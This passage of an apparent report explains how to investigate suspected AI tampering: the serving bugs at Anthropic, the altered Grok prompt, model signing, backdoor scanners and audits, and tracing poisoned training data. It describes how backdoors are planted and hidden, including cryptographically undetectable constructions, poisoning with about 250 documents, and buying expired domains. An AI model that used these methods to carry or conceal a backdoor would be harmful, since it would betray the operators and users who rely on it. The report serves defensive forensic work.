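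Anthropic published dates, the models and platforms involved, the shares of traffic affected by the first bug, and code that reproduces the compiler fault. There is good evidence that altered weights did not cause the second bug. It did not affect the other companies' platforms that offer Claude, and it ended when engineers reversed a configuration change, which would not have repaired an altered weight file.

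Customers with their own logs could compare the dates, and specialists could read the code, but outsiders could not check the traffic figures or the deployment history. The postmortem also doesn't mention any check of the weights. Its statement that the problems were "due to infrastructure bugs alone" therefore relies on Anthropic's word about what else it examined. The postmortem also states that Anthropic never reduces model quality because of demand or server load. That may be true, but finding three bugs doesn't establish a claim about every day the company has operated.

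Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), contains the interim statements. On September 9 it listed two bugs and said the second had affected some Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 requests. The second bug appears to be the compiler fault. Eight days later, the postmortem confirmed the fault only for Haiku 3.5 and said engineers had been unable to reproduce it on Sonnet 4. Under the status labels described earlier, the first statement about Sonnet 4 should have been labeled "assessed".

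Approved changes can look just as odd. In spring 2026 users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to three changes the company had made itself. One added a line to the system prompt telling the model to keep its final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. The line had passed weeks of testing, but one test in a broader set run later showed a 3% drop in performance.

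Locating a behaviour in a model's weights is not enough to show compromise, because someone also has to establish that the change was unauthorized. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that ordinary training had put in the weights. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 66.7% of the mentions but only 2.5% of all responses. OpenAI found that a training reward meant to encourage the personality had favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. An investigator might expect a similar pattern from a backdoor, since the odd word appeared mostly under one condition.

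### The Grok prompt

On May 14, 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began answering questions about baseball and video games with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic, and that the change had circumvented the company's review process. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* has the full text of the explanation. If xAI's account is right, the serving system was compromised. xAI did not report any change to the weights.

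The company gave the time, the component and the general nature of the change, and it began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. It did not publish the altered text, name anyone or explain how the change got past review.

Outsiders could examine the answers while they lasted. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a photo from a dog show and got the same topic back. She told reporters that chatbots normally vary their answers, but Grok kept making nearly identical points, so someone must have hard-coded them, according to Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus...* (2025). Her inference was sound, since such repetition points to an instruction rather than a random fault, but it doesn't show where the instruction was or who put it there. Some of Grok's answers blamed a rogue employee. They aren't evidence of who was responsible, because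 a chatbot has no access to the company's edit history unless someone gives it the records, and Grok may have been repeating posts on X.

Retellings then added to the claim, as they did at the insurer. xAI didn't say in its statement who made the change. An employee is the most natural reading, since the company promised to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review. But Arab News wrote that an employee had made it, and a newsletter ran the headline *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) refers to a modification to the company's "technology", which would also cover the weights.

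Published prompts help outsiders only if they are the prompts in use. In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic posts, and xAI blamed several lines in the system prompt, including one about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The developer Simon Willison pointed out that this line was missing from the history of the published prompts, which xAI updated by hand. Working from the published text, he had earlier guessed that different lines were responsible. Another developer, Ian Bicking, thought it credulous to blame a prompt at all, arguing that a similar edit would not push other companies' models that far. Nobody outside xAI could settle the matter. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a record that could settle such disputes, called model version attestation, which is a verifiable, timestamped link between an answer and the exact model, settings and retrieved data that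 produced it.

### Evidence that the weights changed

Three records can support a claim about weights, and each can also have an innocent explanation.

- A weight file's hash differs from the one in the signed manifest, the developer's list of files and hashes. The file is then not the one the developer signed, but an interrupted download or an engineer who compressed the model to save memory would have the same effect.
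- The storage log has a write event for the weight file. It gives a time and an account, but the account may belong to a scheduled job.
- The deployment history has a new version with no approved change behind it. That is unauthorized by definition, though the person responsible may be an engineer in a hurry.

A hash mismatch, a write from an unexpected account and an unapproved deployment are much stronger evidence together than any one of them alone. Suppose that in 50 of 10,000 episodes of odd output, somebody altered the weights without permission. All 50 produce a hash mismatch. If 2% of the other 9,950 also have a mismatch, for harmless reasons, that adds 199 cases. The chance that a mismatch means tampering is then 50 out of 249, or about 20%. Now suppose that an account with no legitimate reason to access the weight store wrote to the file in 40 of the 50 tampering cases and in 10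 of the 199 harmless ones. When both records are present, the chance of tampering is 40 out of 50, or 80%. An unapproved deployment would raise it further, but perhaps not by much, because one careless engineer could produce all three records.

A hash mismatch doesn't show how large the change is, since altering a single number produces a completely different hash. Investigators who have kept an old copy can compare the two files number by number, but they have to test the model to find out what the change does.

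### How model signing works

A bare list of hashes is not much protection, because an intruder who can replace a weight file may be able to replace the list too. Signing ties the list to whoever made it. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for this. One way to produce such a signature is with the free tools described in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which work as follows:

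1. The program computes a hash for every file in the model's folder and writes a manifest that pairs each file's path with its hash.
2. The training system proves its identity to a certificate authority and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model.
3. The program signs the whole manifest, so a change to any listed file, or to the list itself, makes verification fail.
4. The signature and certificate go into a public log. The company can watch the log for signings it didn't expect, such as one by a rogue insider.
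5. Whoever receives the model recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks that the signature belongs to the expected identity.

Google (2025) recommends verifying a model's signature whenever someone uploads the model to a model hub (a shared repository of models), selects it for an application, or starts another training run from it. Google adds the condition that the training infrastructure was trustworthy. A model poisoned before signing will still have a valid signature.

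Another limit is that signing often covers only some of the files, such as the weights, according to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), even though the format can include configuration files and datasets. The templates that shape the model's input then remain open to change. Signing every file is rare on open model hubs. Hashing also takes time. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, put it at several minutes for a 100-gigabyte model on ordinary processors. An operator with dozens of model variants a day would spend hours on it. Both researchers work at Intel and are proposing a faster method, so they have a reason to stress the delay. Even so, the delay could lead an operator to check a file once and then trust it.

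### Every hash matches and the output is odd

Suppose the insurer signs its model on March 1. On May 10 the assistant starts recommending the same roofing firm to everyone with storm damage. An engineer recomputes the hashes of all 14 files in the model's folder. They match the manifest, and the signature is genuine.

She can now say that the stored files are identical to the ones the insurer signed on March 1. An altered stored file can't be the cause, unless someone swapped a file and restored the original before she looked. In that case, the storage log should have two write events. Several other causes are still possible.

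| What may be wrong | Why the hashes still match | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changed the system prompt | The prompt is in the serving settings, outside the signed folder | Version history of the prompt |
| Someone added an adapter, a small file of extra weights that the server combines with the model | The adapter is a separate file | The server's loading log, and the adapter's own hash |
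| Someone altered the model in running memory | The hashes cover the files on disk, not the copy that the server works from | Behaviour after reloading the verified files |
| Another model is answering | The signed files are intact but not in use | Routing records |
| Someone poisoned the model before March 1 | The insurer signed a model that was already poisoned | Training records and backdoor tests |

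Spoczynski and Melara describe most of these gaps, including the time between checking a file and running it, when an attacker can still change it.

The engineer finds that the server has been loading an unapproved adapter since May 9. Her report can say: "Someone added an unapproved adapter to the claims assistant on May 9. The base model's files have not changed since we signed them." This reports a compromise and identifies the component. If she had checked only that the hashes matched and reported that the model was clean, the roofer would have kept getting the business.

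### What a false claim costs

If she had instead announced that the weights had been altered, the insurer might have taken the base model offline and restored an older copy, and the server would have combined the same adapter with that copy. The Coalition for Secure AI lists retraining from a trusted baseline among the ways to recover, which makes sense when the weights have changed. Here it would have taken weeks of work, and the roofing advice might well have come back. Retraining would not have fixed any of the three bugs at Anthropic, because they were all in the serving systems.

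Acting on a wrong diagnosis can also destroy the evidence for the right one. *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2020), a joint advisory from the cybersecurity authorities of five countries, lists starting repairs before responders have saved the data as a common mistake. Doing so can wipe the contents of memory and warn the intruder. An operator who wrongly blames the model's weights and rebuilds the server may erase the loading log that would have led to the adapter.

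Wrongly reporting that a model was compromised also harms users. If the real cause is a stolen password, the account's owner needs to change it but won't learn that from a notice about a hacked model. Other customers may discard months of sound answers because they think someone else controlled the model when it wrote them.

### Acting before the cause is known

An operator can act to protect people before it has established the cause, because precautions can require less evidence than public claims. Suppose it would cost the insurer $4,000 to go back to an earlier version of the model and $200,000 to leave a tampered one in service. Going back is then worthwhile once the chance of tampering passes 2%, provided that it would stop the harm. The insurer should be at least 80% sure before it tells customers that somebody altered the model, and even then it should call the claim a judgement.

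Anthropic made the same distinction in its postmortem on the compiler fault. It reported that it could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway, "out of an abundance of caution".

Precautions can also destroy evidence. The Coalition advises making forensic copies, including copies of the weights and the retrieval store, before containment. If an agent is sending out money or files, the operator should disconnect its tools before making the copies.

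Users often need a warning before anyone knows the cause, and the warning can describe only the effect. The insurer could write on the first day: "Since May 9 our assistant may have given unreliable advice about storm repairs. Please check with us before hiring anyone it recommended. We have switched it off while we look for the cause."

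## What can testing the model itself reveal about tampering or poisoning?

The insurer traced its roofing advice to an adapter because it had a signed manifest and a loading log. Suppose instead that it had neither, and that it had downloaded the claims model two years ago from a public hub, where the uploader has since closed the account. Nobody kept a hash. The investigator has the weights and can run them, but she has no reliable record of what anyone did to them. She can compare the model with a known good copy, search for a trigger, examine the model's internals, or question it and study the answers. Any of these tests may find a backdoor, but none can rule one out.

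### Comparing with a known good copy

If the original developer still publishes the base model, the investigator can subtract its weights from those of the suspect model. A fine-tuned model never has the same hash as its base, so she has to look at where the weights differ and by how much. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of backdoors edited directly into the weights, recommends this comparison. Fine-tuning and compression change weights broadly, whereas the edits in the study change a few groups of weights by a lot. A backdoor trained into the model is probably harder to see this way, because its changes would be spread out like those of ordinary fine-tuning.

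The comparison also assumes that the base model is clean. If someone poisoned the base, both copies have the backdoor, and subtracting one from the other hides it.

### Searching for the trigger

In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that needs neither a clean copy nor any idea of what the backdoor does. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that language models memorize parts of their training data, and that backdoored models memorize the poisoned examples especially strongly. The scanner makes use of this in three steps:

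1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation. With no question to answer, the model often writes out fragments of its training data, which may include the trigger.
2. It picks out the pieces of text that stand out in these fragments.
3. It inserts each piece into ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the output much more predictable. The scanner ranks the candidates by these signs.

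The search doesn't have to find the exact trigger. For instance, if the trigger is a tag containing the word DEPLOYMENT, a tag that breaks off after DEPLO may also work.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, but its announcement mentions only a "low false-positive rate". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models in the test, a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of them. The scanner was weaker on backdoors that make a model write insecure code, and Microsoft acknowledges that it works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

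It also depends on the model having memorized the poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the first step on a backdoor they had trained themselves, and only 1 of 512 leaked samples was relevant. If someone edits a backdoor into the weights, there are no poisoned examples for the model to leak.

Another approach is to guess the trigger by trying many words. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models from six base models, the largest with 70 billion weights, and trained clean versions for comparison. They assumed that the investigator knows which behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests, but not the trigger. They added each of about 24,000 random words and word fragments to about 150 prompts, then ranked them by how often the behaviour appeared.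 The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor. Three methods that search for a trigger using the model's gradients never found it.

Even 14 out of 28 overstates how well an investigator could expect to do, because the researchers had two advantages an investigator lacks: they had put the real trigger in the pool, and they tried each candidate in the position where they had trained the trigger. The test takes 3.6 million answers from each model for single tokens (words or fragments), and trying every ordered pair from the same pool would take 86 billion.

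Some hits also have nothing to do with a backdoor. For one of the models, 97% of the random candidates made it label harmful messages as safe. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a successful candidate is evidence that someone can elicit the behaviour, but "not proof of a planted trigger". They removed most of the false hits in their tests by also measuring how each candidate affects the link between the weights and the behaviour.

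### Inspecting the weights and internal activity

Haselhorst and colleagues look for hidden behaviour by training a second model to imitate the suspect model. They start with a public model that they assume is clean and train it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity matches the suspect model's. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the imitator learns the ordinary behaviour but not the hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models a wider range of prompts and read the prompts that produce the largest differences in internal activity.

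One of the researchers' test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. On such prompts, the gap between the suspect model and its imitator was about 204 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. On prompts that only resembled this trigger, it was less than 4. An investigator who doesn't know the trigger has to work from such similar prompts, and the researchers added some to the test set by hand because they reasoned that any large collection would contain them. The method identifies suspicious topics but doesn't establish that the model was tampered with. It also flagged politically sensitive topics in the Chinese model Qwen2.5, where the cause may be the developer's own policy rather than tampering.

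Internal activity that accompanies a trigger may not cause the triggered behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with one and eight billion weights in which a trigger made English text continue in French or German. Some internal features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but didn't necessarily control the language switch. An investigator should suppress such a feature and check whether the behaviour stops. Matsuoka also cites probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, which nearly always score a triggered prompt above an ordinary one. Probes are useful for monitoring a model in service, but they can't detect a trigger until somebody supplies it.

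AI systems can now do some of this inspection. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 one model at a time, with two hours to inspect its weights and run it. The AI systems had no clean copy and no hint of the trigger. The researchers also built a simple statistical detector for neurons with unusual weights.

| Test | Models tested | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged |
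|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger scanner | 41 backdoored, 13 clean | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra as auditor | 114 backdoored, 103 clean | 73% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as auditor | The same 217 | 56% | 2% |
| Detector for unusual neurons | 35 backdoored, 31 clean | 91% | 10% |

The rows are not a ranking, because the scanner was tested on poisoned models and the other three on edited ones. The detector had the easiest task, because three of its five measurements were based on knowledge of how the researchers had made the edits, and it was tested only on edits of the same family.

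The two auditors differ most when they raise no alarm. Opus called 96 of the 103 clean models clean, but also 47 of the 114 backdoored ones. Astra never called a model clean. When it raised no alarm, it had either answered "undetermined" or failed to finish. If an investigator starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that a model is backdoored, a "clean" verdict from Opus lowers that to 16%, and a non-answer from Astra lowers it to 10%. Astra's non-answer is more reassuring here because Astra gave it to backdoored models less often than Opus called them clean.

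### Auditing behaviour

A behavioural audit needs only the model's answers. The auditor asks questions on many subjects, repeats some whose normal answers she already knows, and looks for changes. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) automated this by measuring how far the meaning of each answer differed from a baseline. The method classified 92.5% of answers correctly and raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only one backdoored model.

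Ordinary benchmarks can provide a hint of tampering. In tests by Hughes and colleagues, backdoored models' average scores for general ability stayed within about 2.5% of those for clean versions. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, moved by up to 10%. Backdoors that disabled refusals lowered the score, and those that changed the model's tone raised it. An investigator needs a clean version trained in the same way to compare against, and legitimate fine-tuning could also shift the score.

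The larger problem is that tests may not include the trigger. Matsuoka points out that a trigger can be a particular tool, a set of permissions or something that builds up over several turns of conversation. A model that passes every test in a chat window may therefore behave differently as an agent with access to the company's files.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits.

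One kind of backdoor can be hidden in any model if the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions. It uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company builds the check into the model, so that the decision flips when the last digits of the numbers in an application contain a valid signature. To find such an application by testing, the bank would have to forge a signature, but someone who could read the model's code might notice the check.

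A separate construction withstands a tester who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a simple way of training a classifier. An honest trainer draws many rows of random numbers from a bell curve. Each row *g*, with a random offset *b*, turns an input *x* into the feature cos(2π(*g·x* + *b*)), and training adjusts only how much weight each feature gets. The dishonest trainer instead draws rows that look random but have a hidden regularity: for a secret vector *s*, the product *g·s* is almost always very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *s* to the input then moves every cosine by half a turn:

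cos(2π(*g*·(*x* + *s*) + *b*)) ≈ cos(2π(*g·x* + *b*) + π) = −cos(2π(*g·x* + *b*)).

Every feature changes sign, so the classifier's decision flips.

Anyone who knows *s* can spot the regularity at once, but a tester without *s* would have to notice that the rows bunch into thin layers along an unknown direction. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can do this, which cryptographers call the hardness of Continuous Learning With Errors. That assumption rests on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers, but nobody has proved it.

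Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this backdoor with ordinary scientific software, which shows that planting one takes no special cryptographic tools. They also ran statistical tests and found no difference between the backdoored and clean models. The proof is stronger evidence that the backdoor is undetectable, because this is only a negative result from a few tests.

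The signature argument probably carries over to language models, since a long prompt has plenty of room for a hidden signature. If it does, questioning a model can't guarantee that it has no backdoor. The argument about weights doesn't carry over directly. As Collins and colleagues note, it needs inputs that stay meaningful after a small numerical shift, and text consists of separate words. It also relies on random numbers that training doesn't change, whereas training a language model changes weights throughout the model. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether other popular training methods allow the same trick.

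The theorem rules out a scanner that is guaranteed to work on every kind of model. It doesn't show that the backdoors people actually plant in language models are undetectable, and the scanners have found many of them. The paper also suggests a defence that involves no scanning. In the Fourier construction, the dishonest trainer changes only the random numbers, so a client can prevent this attack by supplying those numbers or verifying how the trainer drew them.

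### What a clean scan supports

When a scan finds nothing, the investigator can report that result, which file she tested, which tool she used, and what that tool has caught in trials, but she has no basis for saying that the model is clean. She might write to the insurer: "We scanned the claims model on June 3 with a tool that found 36 of 41 backdoored models in published tests. It found no trigger. The tool works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response, and we have not tested for other kinds."

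The published rate is also too optimistic if an attacker could have chosen a method that the tool misses. If investigators think there is a 30% chance that a model has a backdoor, and a scanner that catches 88% of backdoors and raises no false alarms finds nothing, that chance falls to 5%. If half of the plausible attackers would have used a kind of backdoor that the scanner can't detect, it falls only to about 19%.

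An alarm can also be weak evidence. Suppose a model hub scans 100,000 models, 100 of which have a backdoor. The scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, so it flags 90 backdoored models and 4,995 clean ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged models, or about 1.8%, have a backdoor.

| Chance of a backdoor before the scan | After an alarm | After a clean scan |
|---|---|---|
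| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 49% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 89% | 4% |

The same alarm is therefore unlikely to be right on a hub that scans everything, but much more likely to be right in an investigation that already has other evidence. If the hub ran a second scanner with the same error rates on every flagged model, and the two made their mistakes independently, an alarm from both would be right about 24% of the time. A second scanner that looks for the same pattern as the first would add much less. A better check is to put the candidate trigger into a few hundred fresh prompts and see whether the behaviour follows.

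Even a correct alarm doesn't identify who planted the backdoor. Researchers often poison their own copy of a public model, and Matsuoka warns against treating such a demonstration as proof that the vendor poisoned its release.

### From the behaviour back to the training data

An investigator with access to the training data can also trace an odd answer back to the documents behind it. Suppose she has the insurer's 40,000 claim letters and wants to know which led the model to recommend one roofing firm. The direct method is to remove a letter, retrain the model, and see whether the recommendation becomes less likely. Doing this for each letter would take 40,000 training runs.

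Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They measure how training on a letter *z* pushes the weights and compare that with the push that would make the answer *q* more likely. For *n* letters, the estimated rise in the model's error on the answer after removing one letter is

(1/*n*) ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*),

where ∇*L* is the direction in which the error rises fastest and *H* describes how sharply the error curves around the current weights. A large positive value means that the letter supported the answer. The formula assumes that the weights have settled and that removing a letter changes them only slightly, which is at best roughly true of a large model. It can also miss poison planted in bulk. If someone added 50 nearly identical letters, removing one leaves 49, so each letter may get a low score.

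The investigator can check the estimate by removing all the suspect letters at once and retraining. She needs a comparison, because two training runs on the same data can produce different models. If five models trained without the 200 suspect letters don't recommend the roofing firm, but five trained without 200 random letters do, she has good evidence that the suspect letters caused the recommendation.

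Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues combined these ideas in *Poison Forensics* (2022). Their method starts from a known misclassification and groups the training examples by their effect on the model. It then makes the model approximately "unlearn" one group at a time. If the misclassification persists, the method discards that group as not responsible. It repeats this until only the responsible examples remain. Across six kinds of attack, the method reached at least 98.4% precision (the share of flagged examples that were poison) and 96.8% recall (the share of the poison that it found). These tests used image and malware classifiers, which are far smaller than today's language models and have much simpler outputs.

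Results for language models are more modest. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues searched more than 160 billion tokens of training text for the sources of answers given by a model with eight billion weights. Of the methods they compared, theirs was the best at finding text that influenced an answer, but an ordinary keyword search was better at finding text that stated the relevant fact. Some influential passages only reinforced common names or the type of answer the question called for.

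Such a ranking does not show whether anyone planted a document. The top result for the roofing firm might be a genuine letter from 2019 in which a claims adjuster praised the firm's work, and that letter could have caused the recommendation without any tampering. To call the letter poison, the investigator would need records of who added it, when and why. Conversely, a planted letter may have had no effect on this particular answer.

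Staeves and colleagues observe that most techniques for explaining a model's output produce results with "unquantified uncertainty", which makes them hard to defend in court. Influence scores have the same weakness. An expert who testifies that a letter caused the recommendation should expect to be asked how often the method identifies the wrong letter, and there is usually no answer for a particular company's model. Scanners do have published error rates, but these come from tests on backdoors that researchers planted themselves.

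An investigator could measure some of the uncertainty by planting known backdoors in 20 copies of the insurer's model, fine-tuning another 20 on ordinary letters, and giving all 40 to an analyst who doesn't know which are which. The analyst's error rate would apply to that model and those kinds of backdoor, and the other side could repeat the test.

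## When can a report say that training data were poisoned?

To find out whether anyone planted the letter that led to the roofing advice, the insurer's investigator has to trace who wrote it, how it got into the collection, and which training run used it.

A report can say that training data were poisoned once records establish that someone placed an altered item in the data to change what a model would learn, and that a particular training run used it. To say that the *model* was poisoned, a report also needs evidence that the item changed the model.

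### Four links

| Link | What the investigator has to document | Strongest sentence it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A copy of the item as it stood on a known date | "Our claims folder contains 12 letters about repairs that never took place." |
| Deliberate placement | Who added the item, when and why | "A contractor added 12 forged letters on April 3 so that the assistant would recommend his firm." |
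| Inclusion in training | The altered version of the item, in the data for a named run | "The training run of April 20 used the 12 forged letters." |
| Effect on the model | A comparison with a model trained without the item | "The forged letters made the assistant recommend the firm more often." |

Each sentence relies on the rows above it. If the investigator knows that the run used the letters but not where they came from, she can write only that it used 12 false letters of unknown origin, because somebody may have scanned them into the wrong folder by accident.

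An edit history shows which account made a change and when, but not why. Better evidence of purpose would be a message, a payment, or a strange phrase that appears in every planted item and has no innocent use. If a company floods the web with praise for its own products, those pages are bad training data but not known to be poison, because the company may be trying to fool search engines or shoppers and may never have thought about language models.

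Poisoned data also don't always produce a poisoned model. The planted items may be too few to affect it, later training may undo what it learned from them, or the developer may abandon the run and release a different model. A dataset can be malicious without poisoning a model. In July 2026, one ran code on Hugging Face's servers, but nobody reported that it had changed what any model learned.

### The records for each link

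| Record | What it documents | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Edit or commit history | Which account changed which text, and when | In Git, a common tool for tracking changes, whoever makes a change can enter any name as its author |
| Uploader identity | The account behind a file, sometimes with sign-in or payment details | Someone else may have stolen the account |
| Crawl snapshot | The text of a page when the crawler collected it | The page may have looked different an hour earlier or later |
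| Dataset hash | Whether a file is identical to an earlier copy | Harmless changes alter it too |
| Filtering log | Which items the developer removed before training, and under which rule | A log that has only totals doesn't identify the items that were left |
| Training manifest | Which files, in which versions, a run used | One listed file may contain millions of pages, so the investigator needs the file as well |

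The first two records are mainly relevant to whether someone placed the data deliberately, and the last two to whether the data were included in the training set. None of them can establish that the data affected the model.

A crawl snapshot is better evidence than the live page. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, use Wikipedia to explain why. Developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia publishes twice a month, not on the live site. Moderators usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but if an article is copied before they do, the false text stays in that snapshot permanently. Copying the English articles also takes nearly a day, so a snapshot can miss an edit to one article and include a later edit to another. An investigator who wants to know whether a false edit reached the training data therefore has to open the snapshot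 itself, because the live article and the snapshot's date are not enough to tell.

Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately, so two companies that train on "the same dataset" can receive different images. A hash of each image would reveal the difference, but most of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied had none. One release of the LAION-5B dataset did include hashes, but they covered the text of the address and caption, not the image. Two older collections of faces included hashes of the images, but almost none of the download tools checked them. An investigator who hears that a dataset is hashed should ask what the hash covers and whether anyone checked it.

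### An example with 300 planted pages

Suppose a company trains a language model for insurers. In its March crawl, it finds 300 web pages that falsely claim a certain paint stops water damage. Registration records tie the websites to one marketing agency, and one of the agency's former employees hands over an email in which its director orders pages "for the chatbots to learn from". The company's filter removed 120 of the pages as low-quality text. The company then trained on a random two-thirds of the filtered crawl, and the manifest for that run lists 120 of the remaining 180 pages. Nobody has tested whether these pages affected the model.

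The company can write: "A marketing agency planted at least 300 pages on the web to influence language models. We used 120 of them to train the model we released in June. We have not tested whether they changed its answers." A newspaper that ran the headline "300 fake pages poison insurance AI" would have the number wrong, and nobody has yet shown that the pages affected the AI.

The report needs the words "at least" because the company counted only the pages it recognised. If its reviewers recognise three planted pages in four, the crawl probably contained about 400. The training run would then have used about 160 of them, if the missed pages passed the filter at the same rate as the recognised ones.

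The reason for each removal also matters. If the filter had dropped the 120 pages because they were near-copies of pages it kept, the model would still have been trained on the full false claim, only with fewer repetitions.

A company without a manifest can sometimes establish inclusion if it knows how the sampling worked. If it drew its random two-thirds page by page, the chance that the run missed all 180 remaining pages is one-third to the power of 180, which is effectively zero. But if it drew whole websites, and a single website hosted all 180 pages, that chance is one in three.

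To test the pages' effect, the company could remove all 120 and train the model again, as described earlier for the claim letters. If the manifest gives the order of the data, comparing checkpoints saved before and after the run reached the pages takes less computing. The later checkpoint has also learned from the other data in between, so a difference would only hint that the pages had an effect. If the model recommends the paint no more often than a model trained without the pages, the company should report that result and the questions it asked the models. The data would still have been poisoned, because the agency's purpose would be the same and the manifest would still show that the pages were in the training data.

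### Symptoms and provenance in the Coalition's playbook

The Coalition for Secure AI defines data poisoning as the "deliberate contamination of training data to induce specific model behaviors", which includes a purpose. Its sample playbook for detecting poisoning doesn't ask about purpose. After the start, it has two steps:

1. Software scans the training data for shifts in their overall distribution or for odd labels. It treats any item with an anomaly score above 0.85 as anomalous.
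2. A person compares the results with known poisoning patterns, such as the signatures of backdoors, and reviews the scores to "confirm poisoning likelihood".

The playbook ends after these two steps, both of which look for symptoms. It doesn't require the analyst to find out who added an item or when. Its only two settings are the dataset's location and the anomaly threshold, so the analyst can't specify a training run. Someone who follows the playbook exactly can conclude that certain items are unusual and resemble known poison. That is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that anyone placed the items deliberately or that they were used in training.

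Ordinary events can produce the same symptoms. After a hurricane, the insurer might receive 3,000 letters about roofs in a week, which would shift the distribution of its data far more than a dozen forged letters would. And well-written forgeries might not stand out at all.

The Coalition does label this a detection playbook, and it treats investigation playbooks, which gather evidence about a threat, as a separate type. But its sample library has no investigation playbook for training data. Its requests for provenance are elsewhere in the framework. Besides the tracking of user inputs mentioned earlier, it asks operators to keep inventories of datasets, lists identifying the actor among the tasks of an investigation, and recommends checking that documents are authentic before adding them to a retrieval store. A team could build a provenance step from these, but it would have to connect them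 itself.

Cleanup could also destroy evidence. The Coalition doesn't list training data among the forensic copies to make before containment, and its cleanup advice includes removing poisoned data. A team in a hurry could delete the planted letters before anyone had recorded which account uploaded them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's scheme is better on this point because investigators with full access would hash and sign the datasets as well as the weights.

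### Two experiments on feasibility

Most research on poisoning used to assume that an attacker could change the training data. Carlini and colleagues tested that assumption on ten datasets. Some of the listed images were on websites whose domain names had expired, so anyone could buy the name and serve a different picture. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. They bought six domains from each dataset and, from the requests that arrived over six months, counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They answered every request with an error message, so they didn't poison anything.

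The researchers tested the effect of poisoning separately, on their own copies of the data. They replaced 1,000 of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M and trained a model on the altered dataset. The attack succeeded 60% of the time in changing how the model classified a chosen image.

The researchers also looked for signs that somebody had already used this attack by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In CC3M, a smaller dataset, they found one such domain, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, 183 million images, about 45% of the total, no longer closely matched the originals by August 2022. The researchers examined a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains with changed images and found nothing malicious. Ownership records made the search manageable, because an analyst who treated every changed image as a sign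 of poisoning would have had to suspect nearly half the dataset.

Getting items into a dataset achieves little unless they change the model's behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many it takes. They trained 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on text that included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. Each planted document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. With 250 of them, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, but with 100 they did not.

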